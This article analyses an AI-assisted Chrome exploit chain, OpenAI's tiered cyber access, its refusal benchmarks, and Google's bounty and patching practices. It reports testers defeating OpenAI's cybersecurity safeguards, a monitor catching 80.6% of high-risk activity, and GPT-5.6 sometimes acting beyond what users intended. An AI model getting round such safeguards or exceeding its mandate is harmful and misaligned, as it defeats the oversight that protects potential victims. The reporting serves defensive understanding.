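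Sol turns down more than 98% of the requests in the benchmark, but OpenAI filled it with advanced and sensitive ones, such as requests to develop exploit chains or get past login checks. They are a poor sample of what a security researcher asks for in a working day. OpenAI's policy allows people to use Sol for debugging and for finding vulnerabilities in code when a human leads the work, so the high refusal rate doesn't rule out someone using Sol in an attack on Chrome.

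The benchmark also scores single requests, whereas a project like XBOW's takes many steps. Most of them are ordinary programming that Chrome's own developers do every day, such as working out what a piece of code does, compiling a test version of the browser and finding out why it crashed. The refusal rate for the most sensitive requests is therefore a poor measure of how useful a model is for the other steps.

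A model's willingness to help with exploits can also differ from its skill at writing them, as results in OpenAI's announcement show. ExploitBench gives a model a known V8 bug and measures how far it gets towards a full exploit while protections such as the V8 sandbox remain on. Under the standard limit of 300 turns, Sol with the lighter safeguards that OpenAI gives to approved defenders did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber, even though that version of Sol completed only 2.0% of the requests in the refusal benchmark. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at ExploitGym, another test of turning known bugs into exploits, but worse at finding vulnerabilities and writing them up. The Next Web concluded that the specialised model was better at the narrow offensive task but not at all of the related work.

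Combining the stages into one working attack goes beyond ordinary programming. According to OpenAI's system card, automatic monitors restrict "scaled agentic vulnerability research and chained exploit development" for customers without vetted access. XBOW's project seems to involve both.

Splitting the work among several agents should not have hidden it from OpenAI either. OpenAI says it looks for unsafe patterns across conversations as well as within them, and that it may review or suspend an account after repeated attempts to chain exploits. Either these safeguards did not stop XBOW, or XBOW had permission.

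### Who can get vetted access

OpenAI had offered such permission before August. For the previous model, GPT-5.5, OpenAI described three levels: the standard service, a "Trusted Access for Cyber" level for verified defenders, and a specialised model for work such as authorised penetration testing. OpenAI also offered trusted access to GPT-5.6, according to the July system card. On 10 August, OpenAI expanded Daybreak, its cyber defence program, with two tiers called Blue and Red.

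| Access | Model | Who can use it | What OpenAI restricts | Share of benchmark requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | GPT-5.6 Sol | The general public | The model refuses some requests, and separate filters block others | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol | Approved people and organisations doing defensive work | The model still refuses some requests, but OpenAI removes filters that block defensive work | 2.0% |
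| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Approved teams that do advanced vulnerability research, exploit development or simulated attacks | The model refuses far fewer requests | 95.0% |

Removing the filters raises the result only from 1.5% to 2.0%, which suggests that most of the refusals on the benchmark come from Sol's training. The filters may matter more in everyday work. OpenAI acknowledges that they can block legitimate defensive work, and says that Sol's filters block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models.

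OpenAI recommends Blue for most defenders. Applicants to either tier need a legitimate purpose and authorisation for the systems they test. OpenAI checks their identity, monitors their use and makes them accept legal conditions. From 1 September, it also required individual members to protect their accounts with a hardware security key, a physical device that makes a stolen password much less useful. These measures matter because an approved account would be valuable to a criminal.

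Even when customers are vetted, a model with fewer restrictions can do harm by mistake. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended, though it rarely did so. An agent that does this while testing an exploit could break into someone else's computer. OpenAI therefore advises Daybreak customers to keep their agents away from sensitive systems and the open internet.

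OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown vulnerabilities in Chrome's V8 engine that together bypassed the V8 sandbox, and reported them to Google. Help Net Security wrote that the pair could escape "the browser's sandbox", which could suggest a full exploit chain, but OpenAI claimed only to have bypassed the V8 sandbox, an inner barrier. XBOW got further with Sol, the less specialised model, and a researcher who knew the target.

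### Which access XBOW had

It is unknown whether XBOW used the standard service or had vetted access in early August. The Hacker News calls Sol "publicly available", which is true in both cases. XBOW's press release, in the translation 中央社 carried, names the model but not the terms of access. ilSoftware.it's *Chrome violato in 6 giorni con l'AI* (2026) reports that the $40,000 went on API calls, which means XBOW's software sent requests directly to OpenAI and XBOW paid by use. Approved defenders use the same model under the same name, so this doesn't show which kind of access XBOW had.

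Other researchers have been more open. Security Boulevard's *Hacking Safari with GPT 5.4* (2026) says near the beginning that the work relied on OpenAI's trusted access program.

Vetted access seems the more likely explanation. XBOW is the kind of company OpenAI designed the program for, and chained exploit development is the kind of work OpenAI says it restricts for everyone else. OpenAI's Clint Gibler also praised the project in XBOW's press release, which would be strange if XBOW had broken OpenAI's rules. None of this is proof, since OpenAI's monitoring could have missed the work. In a deliberately difficult test, it caught 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity activity.

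XBOW is less likely to have used GPT-5.6-Cyber, even though OpenAI gave some customers early access to it. Dolan-Gavitt names Sol, and XBOW would have had little reason to name the wrong model in a press release that quoted OpenAI.

Calling the model "public" suggests that anyone with the money could have had the same help. If XBOW used the standard service, that is true, and OpenAI's restrictions failed to stop work that they were supposed to stop. If XBOW had vetted access, it used a public model with permissions that the public did not have. A criminal with the same skills would have had to deceive OpenAI to get that access, defeat its safeguards or manage with a model that blocked more of the work. The case would then reflect fairly well on vetted access, because a company that OpenAI had checked found serious bugs and reported them to Google.

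Both cases also required a specialist, and OpenAI does not control who has one. XBOW or OpenAI could settle the question of access with a short statement.

### The argument for releasing such models

OpenAI's argument for wide access is mostly about timing. In *The Defender's Window*, Greg Brockman, the company's president, argues that AI is making old security gaps easier to find and exploit, and that defenders can use the same abilities to close them if they act now. OpenAI had already argued for "democratizing" AI-powered defence in April, in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026). By September, more than 150 organisations had joined OpenAI's call for collective action, according to *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*.

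The argument has a sound basis, because a software maker can fix a flaw once and protect everyone who installs the update, while an attacker needs the flaw to stay open. It also makes sense to involve outsiders, since XBOW found three bugs that Google had missed despite having excellent security engineers and its own AI models. Gibler made a similar point about the Chrome work, saying that OpenAI wants to give these abilities to more defenders.

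But OpenAI's case also depends on the system card's claim that GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks, so wide access helps defenders more than attackers for now. XBOW's six-day exploit weakens that claim, at least where a specialist directs the agents. The advantage OpenAI describes may hold for most users but be much smaller for the most dangerous ones.

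David Brumley, chief AI and science officer at the security company Bugcrowd, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was weaker than Anthropic's Mythos at exploiting Chrome bugs. But he said more people could use GPT-5.5 to develop exploits because it was more widely available. A slightly worse tool could do more damage if thousands of people have it. The blogger thezvi wrote of the XBOW case in *AI #190*, "Luckily for us it was the good guys this time."

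OpenAI replies that its safeguards make misuse harder to carry out and easier to detect, especially on a large scale. This is only a partial answer, because the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, defeated the cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing before the release, often within hours. OpenAI worked to close the gaps that the institute reported, but the institute expected to find more. Its testers had inside information about the safeguards that ordinary attackers would lack, but a patient and well-funded group should probably still expect some help from a public model.

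### The argument for holding them back

Anthropic, by contrast, withheld Mythos Preview from general release in the spring of 2026. It gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable tool.

The public can benefit from an unreleased model. Kumari reports that another unreleased Claude model found many flaws in Chrome, for which Google assigned 62 CVEs and issued fixes. This made everyone who updated Chrome safer, and no attacker had access to the model.

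Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* reports that some critics saw Mythos as a marketing exercise, or thought Anthropic lacked the computing power to offer it widely and presented this as caution. These claims could both be partly true without making the decision to limit access wrong, since a company can profit from a policy that also reduces harm. The article also says the publicity was good for security because it warned people about what was coming.

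The same author makes a better objection, that withholding one model only delays the problem because attackers who cannot use Mythos will use the next version or the one after that. XBOW's exploit gives this some support. A few months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, a specialist built a Chrome chain with a model that OpenAI had released. But a delay still helps if defenders use it well, since a bug that Google fixes in May is no longer there for an attacker with a better model in August.

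Restricted release also leaves a private company to decide who deserves protection first. Any such company would probably include Google and Microsoft, but it might leave out a small company whose software runs in a few hundred hospitals, or an independent researcher who would have examined that software. OpenAI's approach is better for both, provided its vetting is quick enough and does not favour large customers.

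The two companies' practices are more similar than their dispute suggests. OpenAI restricts GPT-5.6-Cyber and held back Astra, while Anthropic sells other capable models to the public. They disagree mainly about how capable a model must be before a company should withhold it from the public. Since June, the US government has also had a say in that.

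## What the $250,000 reward paid for

Google paid XBOW through the Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (Chrome VRP), a bug bounty program it started in 2010. By February 2012, Google was also offering fixed rewards for Chrome exploits. The Chromium Blog that month listed $40,000 for an exploit that combined at least one Chrome bug with bugs in other software.

### What Google asks of a report

Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* (March 2025 version) ask reporters for a small test file that triggers the bug, clear steps for reproducing it and a record of where the program failed. To earn the highest amounts, a reporter must also supply a working exploit that web content can start without any action by the user. The bug must be in a version of Chrome that Google has distributed, including Chrome Beta.

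Once Google has fixed a bug, a panel has full discretion over whether to pay for the report and how much, so most of the published amounts are maximums. The panel can pay extra for an unusually clever bug, or treat several related reports as one.

A duplicate normally earns nothing, because Google pays only for the first usable report of a bug it did not know about. According to Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ*, Google also treats a bug as known if its own automated tests find it within 48 hours of the report. The first-report rule has two exceptions. A reporter who files an incomplete report to reserve a place in the queue can lose that place to someone who later files a complete one. If Google's engineers use a better second report to understand or fix the bug, the two reporters may split the reward.

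Google encourages people to report bugs first and send the exploit later, ideally within six weeks, though someone building a full chain might want to keep the bugs secret until the whole attack works. Early reporting reduces the risk that someone else reports the same bugs first. It is unclear whether XBOW reported its bugs one at a time or all together, but its campaign lasted only six days, so waiting was less risky than it would have been for a team that needed six months.

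### What counts as a full chain

Under rules Google introduced in April 2026, a full-chain exploit of Chrome's browser process on the latest operating systems and hardware can earn up to $250,000, according to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million* (2026). OpenNET, a Russian technology site, says the exploit must get past every layer of the browser's isolation and run code on the system when someone opens a web page. XBOW's attack ended in the crash handler rather than the main browser process, but both run outside the process sandbox, and Google evidently accepted the result as a full chain.

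Google offers a further $250,128 if a chain also defeats MiraclePtr, a protection that makes Chrome crash safely when a use-after-free error occurs. XBOW did not receive this bonus. The two payments together would come to just over $500,000, so The Hacker News's description of $250,000 as the most Google offers for a single report is right only for the basic reward.

### The first under new rules, but no record

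Dolan-Gavitt calls the payment the first $250,000 full-chain reward under the April 2026 rules. XBOW's claim is accurate but narrow, because those rules were only about three months old when the company finished the chain.

Google had paid $250,000 for a Chrome bug a year earlier, although *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit* (Cubbins, 2026) called the new reward a record. The earlier reward, which became public in August 2025, went to a researcher known as Micky for CVE-2025-4609, a flaw in Mojo, the system that Chrome's processes use to communicate. Google had raised its maximum Chrome reward to $250,000 in August 2024 to encourage "deeper research", according to TechRadar's *Google increases Chrome bug bounty rewards up to $250,000*.

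Like XBOW, Micky opened Calculator to show that the exploit worked. It succeeded 70–80% of the time, according to SecurityWeek's *Chrome Sandbox Escape Earns Researcher $250,000*. According to Хакер's *ИБ-специалист получил 250 000 долларов за уязвимость обхода песочницы в Chrome* (2025), Google's panel called the flaw a very complex logic bug and praised the analysis in the report. Neither payment is Google's largest for a set of bugs, since it paid a researcher called gzobqq $605,000 in 2022 for a chain of five flaws in Android.

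Micky and XBOW each received $250,000, but for different things. Micky's bug crossed only the process sandbox. Security.NL's *Google beloont onderzoeker met 250.000 dollar voor melden van Chrome-lek* pointed out that an attacker would have needed a second flaw for a complete attack. XBOW's chain started from an ordinary web page and crossed both sandboxes.

XBOW's chain might have earned more under the March 2025 rules. Google then offered $250,000 for a sandbox escape that started from a renderer the attacker already controlled, plus up to $55,000 if the report also showed how to take over the renderer, for a possible total of $305,000. In 2026 Google stopped paying extra for renderer takeovers, so its maximum reward for a complete attack seems to have fallen, even though the headline figure stayed at $250,000.

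The 2023 rules rewarded being first more directly. Vumetric's *Google triples rewards for Chrome sandbox escape chain exploits* (2023) reports that Google offered triple the normal reward for the first full chain and double for later ones. Amy Ressler of Chrome's security team said such exploits help Google see how attackers might get in and which features to strengthen. This is a good reason to pay more for a chain than for its separate bugs. XBOW's chain, for instance, exposed a weakness in how an image decoder and the V8 sandbox fit together.

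### How AI changed the program

The April rules were largely a response to AI. Bug reports of every kind increased in early 2026, and by March Google had received more than in all of 2025, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). Sorting one report used to take an employee from five minutes to more than half an hour, so a thousand worthless reports would take from 83 to more than 500 hours. Someone with an AI model could produce that many at little cost.

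Google therefore automated much of the sorting. Its system now removes spam and duplicates, tries to reproduce each bug on the affected version of Chrome, estimates its severity and sends it to the right developer. Google estimates that this saves developers hundreds of hours a month.

Google had also improved its own search for bugs. Early in 2026 it built AI agents that looked for flaws throughout Chrome, and they found a sandbox escape that had been in the code for more than 13 years. Chrome 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 major versions combined. Outsiders were now competing with Google to find bugs, and reporting one that its agents had already found was of little use.

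Google said rewards under the new rules would favour "categories that remain more challenging for automated AI tooling to find". Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* reports that the basic reward for a memory error fell to $500, with higher payments for bugs that an attacker could reach and exploit more easily. Google also began to prefer short reports that demonstrate a problem over long ones that describe it, since AI had made long write-ups easy to produce.

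Six months later, Google partly reversed the cuts. *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* (Gangwar, 2026) reported the increases on 13 October, the day XBOW published its exploit. Google raised the basic reward for a memory error to $2,000 and now pays a flat $5,000 for a bug in the V8 sandbox. According to Help Net Security's *Google quadruples Chrome bug bounty base pay*, the new amounts also apply to reports submitted after 30 April that Google had not yet judged. This was more generous than usual, because Google normally applies the rules in force when a report arrives.

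| Finding | March 2025 | From April 2026 | From October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory error in the renderer, basic report | Up to $7,000 | $500, more for serious cases | $2,000, more for serious cases |
| Complete attack, from web page to computer | Up to $305,000 | Up to $250,000 | Up to $250,000 |

The October increases suggest that the spring cuts had discouraged some reports that Google wanted. But a basic report still earns less than it could in early 2025, and Google has kept its largest rewards for work that is hard to automate.

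Google set out to reward work that is difficult for AI tools, but the first full-chain prize under the new rules went to an XBOW researcher directing AI agents. The plan still makes sense if the hard part is choosing leads and joining the pieces into a chain, which XBOW's people did. If agents learn to do that too, the plan will work less well, because Google could receive many more full chains and might have to pay $250,000 for each.

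XBOW delivered an attack that Google could run, but Google has had trouble with automated submissions to another of its reward programs. *Google praised AI for finding bugs* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that Google had temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source program after a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid. In March, Google had complained about bugs that AI models had made up.

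### Did the attempt pay for itself?

Dolan-Gavitt estimates that the six-day campaign cost roughly $40,000 in API charges. XBOW calculated this from usage in its saved Codex logs, so it may differ from what the company paid. The estimate works out to about $6,700 a day, or $280 an hour if the agents ran around the clock.

The $250,000 reward was 6.25 times the $40,000 cost. If every attempt cost that much and every success earned the same reward, a team would break even when 16% of its attempts succeeded (40,000 ÷ 250,000). For example, five failures and one success would leave it $10,000 ahead.

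That is a big change from the work Dolan-Gavitt describes before language models. A team of four that needed six to nine months would have earned about $7,000 to $10,400 per person per month from a $250,000 reward, before paying for equipment or failed attempts. Specialists with these rare skills could probably have earned more elsewhere, so a bounty would have been a poor reason to start the work.

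But the API charges leave out other costs, most obviously pay. If, for illustration, a browser specialist costs an employer $25,000 a month, the six days add about $7,500 and raise the break-even rate to 19%.

The months before August matter much more to whether the project made money. After the API charges, XBOW had $210,000 of the reward left, enough at the same assumed rate to pay one specialist for a little over eight months. Four people working full time for two months on the first chain would have used nearly all of it, not counting the AI charges for that work. XBOW has not said what Google paid for that chain, if anything, so the whole project may have made or lost money.

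XBOW nearly lost the award because of duplicates, which are bugs that Google already knows about. Suppose each of a chain's three bugs has an independent 20% chance of being a duplicate, and one duplicate disqualifies the chain. Then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of working chains earn the reward. If the team has an equally good spare for every bug, a stage fails only when Google knows about both bugs, which has a 4% chance, and about 88% of chains earn the reward.

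| Costs and risks included | Attempts that must produce a working chain to break even |
|---|---|
| API charges | 16% |
| API charges and six days' pay | 19% |
| The same, with a 20% chance that Google knows each bug | 37% |
| The same, with a spare for every bug | 21% |

The assumed pay and the 20% are only examples, and finding backup routes also costs money. Still, the table shows why XBOW's backup routes were worth having. The risk is likely to grow as more people, and Google, search the same code with similar models.

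A team that finds bugs but cannot chain them together can still recover some of its costs by reporting them separately. At the October rates, three bugs like XBOW's might earn around $23,000: up to $8,000 for the one in Maglev, $5,000 for the V8 sandbox escape and up to $10,000 for the one in Crashpad, if Google paid the rate for a bug in the main browser process. That is less than a tenth of the full-chain reward and would not cover the API charges.

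Nobody outside XBOW can estimate the success rate. The company has described two chains, and only one is known to have earned a reward. If it also ran campaigns that found nothing, it has not published them. Other teams that spent $40,000 and found nothing would have little reason to announce it either. It is therefore unknown whether XBOW or anyone else can regularly reach the 16% success rate needed to break even.

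Judging by the program's totals, few people could live on such rewards. In 2025 Google paid just over $3.7 million to more than 100 people who reported Chrome bugs, and the top earner received $811,000, according to SecurityWeek. A $250,000 reward would have been almost 7% of that year's total. In 2026 Calif received $117,000 for its five-bug chain.

The reward was probably a minor consideration for XBOW. It equals about 0.2% of the $120 million the company raised in March, and the publicity helps sell its product. An independent researcher with $40,000 in savings would take a much bigger risk by pursuing the same reward.

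### Why the reward is not a market price

Google sets the $250,000 reward itself and can change it whenever its priorities change, so the figure shouldn't be treated as what a Chrome exploit is worth. Google cut the basic reward for memory errors in April and quadrupled it in October, though it's very unlikely that the bugs became four times as valuable in between.

Google pays for information that lets it fix the bugs, whereas an attacker pays for bugs that stay secret and unfixed. Chromium's FAQ says that exploit brokers, who buy and resell exploits, may pay more than Google, though it gives no prices. It warns that brokers pay for the finder's silence and that their customers may use the exploit against activists and dissidents. Google does not reward a bug that someone has already disclosed to a broker.

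The reward can still affect the exploit market. A researcher who could collect $250,000 legally has less reason to sell to a broker, so the broker may have to offer more. The reward does little to stop attackers who build their own exploits. The cost of a campaign matters more to them, and many criminal organisations could afford $40,000 in AI charges.

XBOW has promised to use the reward to keep providing security for non-governmental organisations with its own technology, according to the press release that 中央社 carried. The release does not name the organisations or say how much work the money will cover. Under the March 2025 rules, XBOW could instead have donated the reward to charity through Google's donation partner, and Google would normally have doubled it to $500,000. XBOW's plan keeps the money within the company, though a small organisation that could not otherwise afford security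 testing may benefit more from free testing than from a donation.

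## How the fixes were made and reached users

Google released the fix for the Crashpad bug 18 days after XBOW finished its chain, and the fix for the V8 bug nine days after that. XBOW waited another 40 days before publishing its account.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since XBOW finished |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | XBOW finished the chain | 0 |
| 13 August | Dolan-Gavitt reported the Crashpad bug | 6 |
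| 25 August | Google released the Crashpad fix | 18 |
| 3 September | Google released the V8 fix | 27 |
| 13 October | XBOW published its account | 67 |

Google's release notes support these dates. CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2026/VULN865* (2026), a bulletin from the security team of France's research network, reproduces the notes for Chrome 152 under the date 25 August. In them, Google (2026) credits Dolan-Gavitt with reporting the Crashpad bug on 13 August. CERT-FR's *CERTFR 2026 AVI 1112* (2026), a French government advisory, lists the V8 bug's identifier alongside Google's bulletin of 3 September.

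It is unclear why the Crashpad report came six days after the chain was complete. XBOW may have needed the time to write the report, or the bug may have been a late replacement for the one Google already knew about.

The release came 12 days after that report, which was quick compared with other fixes in the same update. Google itself had reported nine of the ten critical bugs between 25 May and 9 July, so those fixes took 47 to 92 days to reach users. Google had known about a less serious bug, in autofill, since September 2021. Google may have handled XBOW's report faster because the bug was part of a working attack.

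### An identifier on the wrong bug

Only two of the three bugs have a confirmed public identifier:

| Bug | Identifier | First fixed version on Windows | Release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| V8 (Maglev) | CVE-2026-85045 | 152.0.7977.82 | 3 September |
| Animated-WebP decoder | None confirmed | A version of Chrome 152 | Unclear |
| Crashpad | CVE-2026-78952 | 152.0.7977.65 | 25 August |

XBOW's press release mistakenly assigned CVE-2026-85045 to the WebP bug. The Hacker News pointed out that Google and XBOW's technical account both use that number for the V8 bug. The public record, as copied in Docker's *CVE-2026-85045*, also describes a high-severity V8 error, of the kind where a program checks something and then uses it after it may have changed.

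The mix-up makes little difference to someone with one computer, because version 152.0.7977.82 has all three fixes. It is more of a nuisance for people who manage thousands of machines and track flaws by number. The number in the press release leads them to the wrong bug, and they have no number for the right one.

Google's August notes also list CVE-2026-79216, a medium-severity memory error that XBOW found in Blink, the part of Chrome that also contained the WebP bug. XBOW reported it on 20 July, 13 days before the six-day run began, and Google paid $1,000 for it. It could be mistaken for the missing entry, but nothing published connects it with the chain. XBOW was already finding bugs in Chrome in July, which is another reason not to treat the six days as a start from nothing.

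### Were a billion people exposed?

XBOW said in the headline of its press release that the flaws affected a billion users. Playtech pointed out that this figure is the number of Chrome users on Windows who might have been exposed, not the number of actual victims.

Even as a count of people at risk, the figure depends on whether all three bugs were ever present together in Stable, Chrome's ordinary release. XBOW demonstrated the attack on Chrome Beta. According to Google's *Chrome 152 beta* (2026), version 152 entered Beta on 30 July, three days before XBOW began. Most people were then using version 151, which Google had released in July (Google, 2026).

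Version 152 already contained the Crashpad fix when it became the main Stable release on 25 August, so a fully updated Stable browser could not have had all three bugs from that day on. If ordinary users were ever exposed to the complete chain, it was in version 151 or earlier, except for the small percentage who receive each new version early.

The main doubt is whether the WebP bug reached Stable. Google says that it publicly documents every security bug that does. It has published entries for the V8 and Crashpad bugs, which suggests that both reached Stable. If the WebP bug was new in version 152 and Google removed it during the Beta period, it would not have needed an entry, and XBOW's finished chain would never have worked on an ordinary user's browser. Google may instead have listed the bug under a number that nobody has publicly linked to XBOW.

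The published evidence doesn't show which of these is right, so the estimate of a billion is an upper limit and may be far too high for this chain. Even if it is, users of version 151 weren't necessarily safe, because XBOW had backup routes and might have found another way through.

### From source code to a restarted browser

When Chrome's developers fix a bug, they put the fix into Chromium's main source code, where anyone can read it. New code then goes through test versions and normally takes weeks to reach Stable. In late August, for example, the Dev channel was on version 154, Beta was on 153 and Stable was on 152. For serious security bugs, Google copies the fix directly into the current Stable version, then watches for new crashes.

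Google rolls out each release over days or weeks. Chrome downloads the update in the background but keeps running the old version until the user restarts the browser, so someone who only closes the laptop lid could have the fix on disk for weeks without being protected by it. Malwarebytes' *Update Chrome before you browse again* (2026) warns that people who never close their browser can fall behind, and that a faulty extension can block an update.

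The patch gap opens when the fix appears in the public source code. An attacker can then compare the code before and after the change, work out what was wrong and write an exploit for browsers that still have the bug. The gap closes on each computer when its user starts the fixed version. Google can shorten the wait for a release, but for now the delay after that depends mostly on users.

Keeping bug reports private until most users have the fix limits what attackers can learn, but a majority is a low threshold for software this popular. Out of a billion users, almost 500 million could still be running the old version when the details come out. The restriction also doesn't hide the changed code.

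It is unclear when Google put the fixes for XBOW's bugs into the public code. If Google first learned of the Crashpad bug from XBOW's report, that fix was in the public code for at most 12 days before Google released it. By waiting until 13 October, XBOW gave users 40 more days to restart Chrome after the last fix.

### Attackers got there before the update

Other people were exploiting the patch gap in the same weeks. On 7 August, the day XBOW finished, a fix for a different V8 bug, CVE-2026-85046, went into Chromium's public code. Google released it to Stable users on 3 September, in the same update as the fix for XBOW's V8 bug.

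Attackers were using the flaw before users could install the fix. *Once in a BlueMoon*, a report by the security company Proofpoint, dates the first attack the company saw to 28 August, 21 days after the fix became public and six days before users could install it. The attackers used BlueMoon, an exploit kit (a ready-made package of exploits) that four espionage groups adopted within days of one another. Besides this flaw, the kit relied on the V8 bug that Jihyeon Jeong had reported on 6 August and on a flaw in older versions of Windows. Proofpoint thinks the kit's developer probably worked from Chromium's public fixes.

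Google calls attacks based on a public fix n-day attacks, but Proofpoint calls the two V8 bugs "patch-gap" zero-days. Google had a fix, but ordinary users couldn't install it. As CyberScoop reported, the bugs therefore worked like zero-days in the browsers people had.

The numbers of the two V8 bugs are easy to confuse, because XBOW's ends in 85045 and the one used in BlueMoon ends in 85046. Nothing published suggests that the BlueMoon attackers used any of XBOW's bugs.

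### Browsers and apps that update later

Microsoft Edge, Brave, Opera, Vivaldi and several other browsers are built on Chromium, so they inherit its flaws and need their own updates, as The Next Web (2026) noted when Google released the 3 September fixes. Their makers have to test Google's fix with their own changes before sending it out, which gives attackers extra time. TechRadar's *Multiple hacking groups found using the same Chrome malware* suggests that the BlueMoon groups made so little effort to hide because this window is short.

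The delay can be small. According to ALT Linux's *ALT-PU-2026-14155-1* (2026), the distribution published a Chromium package with Google's 25 August fixes on 28 August. Google also updates its own products on different schedules. When Chrome 152 reached Windows, the Stable release for Chromebooks was still based on version 151, and a long-term version based on 144 received only selected fixes.

Desktop apps can be much further behind. Many display their windows with a private copy of Chromium, which changes only when the app's developer ships a new version. Updating Chrome doesn't affect it. In April, the Hacktron article listed the versions on one computer. Chrome was then at version 147, but Notion's copy came from version 144, Discord's from 138 and Slack's from 132.

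One person's computer is a small sample, and the apps may have updated since. An app that mostly shows its own content is also harder to attack than a browser, which routinely opens untrusted pages. But waiting 40 days before publication does little to protect people using software that is many months out of date.

### How Google uses AI to find and fix bugs

Google had begun to change this process before XBOW's six days. In a post on 30 July, it described using AI at nearly every stage. The most visible result was 1,072 security bugs fixed in Chrome 149 and 150.

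The agents that search for bugs have access to Chrome's past vulnerabilities and the full history of its code. Google runs them over the same code several times, because a model can miss a bug on one run and find it on the next. Google also encourages developers to write short files that explain the trust boundaries in their code. A separate "critic" agent uses these files to assess the findings.

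Such files could be useful against bugs like those in XBOW's chain, each of which came from code that relied on something another part of the system could change. They will only help if developers describe the boundaries correctly. For example, a Crashpad file that listed a paused process as trustworthy would have repeated the original mistake.

Google has also automated part of the repair work. One agent writes several possible fixes and the critic picks the best. The two then go through rounds of review, much as programmers do. Other agents write tests for the different systems Chrome runs on. Google says this can save developers up to several weeks. A human developer still reviews the fix. AI now drafts fixes for most of Chrome's vulnerabilities, though Google doesn't say how many of these developers accept, or whether AI drafted the fixes for XBOW's bugs.

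Catching a bug before it enters Chrome takes less work than fixing it later. Google's AI tools check new changes every 24 hours, and in May they stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users. Google wants these tools to detect when a small change in one place makes safe code elsewhere dangerous.

Google is also releasing updates more often so that fixes reach users sooner. It is moving to a new major version every two weeks, with security updates every week, and in July it was testing two security releases a week. Release notes from late summer suggest that it was keeping up this pace, with four updates containing 595 fixes between 25 August and 8 September. Google released Chrome 152 on 25 August with 327 security fixes. An update described in Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) added 26 more, and the 3 September update added another 12, according to Help Net Security's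 *Google patches actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-85046)*. Chrome 153 followed on 8 September with 230 fixes.

### Writing code that cannot fail in this way

Google also wants to introduce fewer of these bugs. Most of Chrome is written in C++, which lets a program accidentally write outside the memory set aside for it. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent this in ordinary code, either by rejecting the program before it runs or by stopping it when the error occurs. Google is using Rust to replace the parts of Chrome with the worst records, including image decoders, font software and code that reads complicated data formats.

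Rust would probably have stopped two of XBOW's three bugs. A WebP decoder written in Rust could still have used the wrong dimensions, but Rust's checks should have blocked the write outside its memory. The user might have seen a broken image or a crashed tab. The checks should also have blocked the overflow in the Crashpad handler. Google doesn't name Crashpad among the parts it plans to replace, but it wants to use Rust for new components that run with high privileges. The third bug was in the Maglev compiler, where a memory-safe language is little help.

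Rewriting a browser takes years, so Google is also adding protections to the existing C++. Ninety-seven percent of the code that Chrome's developers wrote themselves now passes strict automatic checks for unsafe memory use. Google is extending these checks to outside libraries such as ANGLE, a graphics component that appears repeatedly in the August list of fixes. It expects such protections to bring diminishing returns within a few years, partly because checks made while a program runs slow it down.

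Google announced in October 2025 that it would drop libxslt, the 1999 library behind the Chrome zero-day of November 2026. According to Information Age's *Melbourne researcher discovers Chrome bug in 27yo code*, support ended on 17 November 2026, eight days after Google released an emergency fix for the library.

### Do defenders keep the advantage?

Google ended its July post by claiming that its work is "ensuring the advantage remains firmly with defenders". There is some evidence for this. Security Affairs' *Google fixes the seventh actively exploited Chrome zero-day of 2026* counted seven Chrome bugs between the start of the year and early September that attackers had used before users could get a fix. Google fixed well over a hundred times as many bugs in two versions of Chrome. XBOW's bugs were also gone from updated browsers well before the public heard of them.

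But the seven are only the attacks that somebody noticed, and an attacker needs just a few bugs. The fixes also create a risk, because each one in the public code hints at a flaw that most users still have, and there were 595 in two weeks. AI, which helps Google write the fixes, can also help attackers work out the flaws from them.

Google's post attributes much of the remaining risk to the wait for users to restart. It says that sorting, fixing, testing and releasing takes one to two days, so a slow restart can matter more than anything Google does. A person who left Chrome open from 24 August until the evening of 8 September would have missed all four updates, and more frequent releases don't protect someone who doesn't restart. Malwarebytes' *BlueMoon exploit kit turns Chrome and Windows flaws into attacks* (2026) calls putting off updates a "dangerous gamble" for this reason.

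The events of August fit Google's explanation less well. The Crashpad fix took 12 days from report to release, and the fix for the first BlueMoon bug was public for 27 days before Stable users could get it. During the first six days of the BlueMoon attacks, even someone who restarted Chrome every morning would have been vulnerable, because Google had not yet released the fix to Stable. One to two days may be how long Google takes in an emergency. It fixed the libxslt bug three days after an anonymous report in November, but 28 days after Arni Hardarson first reported it.

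So Google's claim is more convincing for finding bugs than for delivering the fixes. XBOW built its attack in six days without being told about the bugs. An attacker who starts from a published fix already knows where one of the bugs is and may need less time. If so, a fix that stays public for a week before its release, or on disk for a week before a restart, gives a capable attacker enough time.

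Google's most promising answer is dynamic patching, which would replace parts of Chrome while the browser is running. Those parts would include the renderer, which contained two of XBOW's three bugs. Patching either one this way would have broken the chain without a restart. In July Google was still developing the feature. It had already made Chrome restart itself on Macs when no windows are open, but XBOW's attack was on Windows. Companies can set Chrome to remind employees about an update and eventually force a restart. Other users have to notice the message in the corner of the window and click it.

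## How the result compares with other AI-built browser exploits of 2026

XBOW's chain was one of several browser exploits built with AI in 2026. Some teams had to find their own bugs, while others started from bugs that Google had already fixed. Some attacked software that lacked a browser's main protections, and the amount of human help varied a lot. The projects still sound alike in headlines, partly because so many of them end with Calculator opening.

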